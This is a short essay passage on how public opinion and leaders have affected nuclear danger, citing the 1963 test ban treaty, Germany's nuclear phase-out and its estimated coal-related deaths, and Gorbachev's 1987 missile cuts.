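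The public has sometimes reduced a danger that governments created. Public alarm about radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But they went on testing underground, and their arsenals kept growing.

Voters can also choose the more dangerous option. Germany closed its nuclear power stations with broad public support after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because Germany burned more coal. Citizens who had heard this evidence might have decided differently, which is a reason to prefer deliberation to a quick vote.

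Some of the largest reductions in nuclear danger came from Mikhail Gorbachev, who had never won a competitive election. In 1987 he agreed to destroy 1,846 Soviet missiles in return for the destruction of 846 American ones. Mass protests in the West had helped put such cuts on the agenda, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. But an elected Soviet leader might not have been able to accept such unequal terms.
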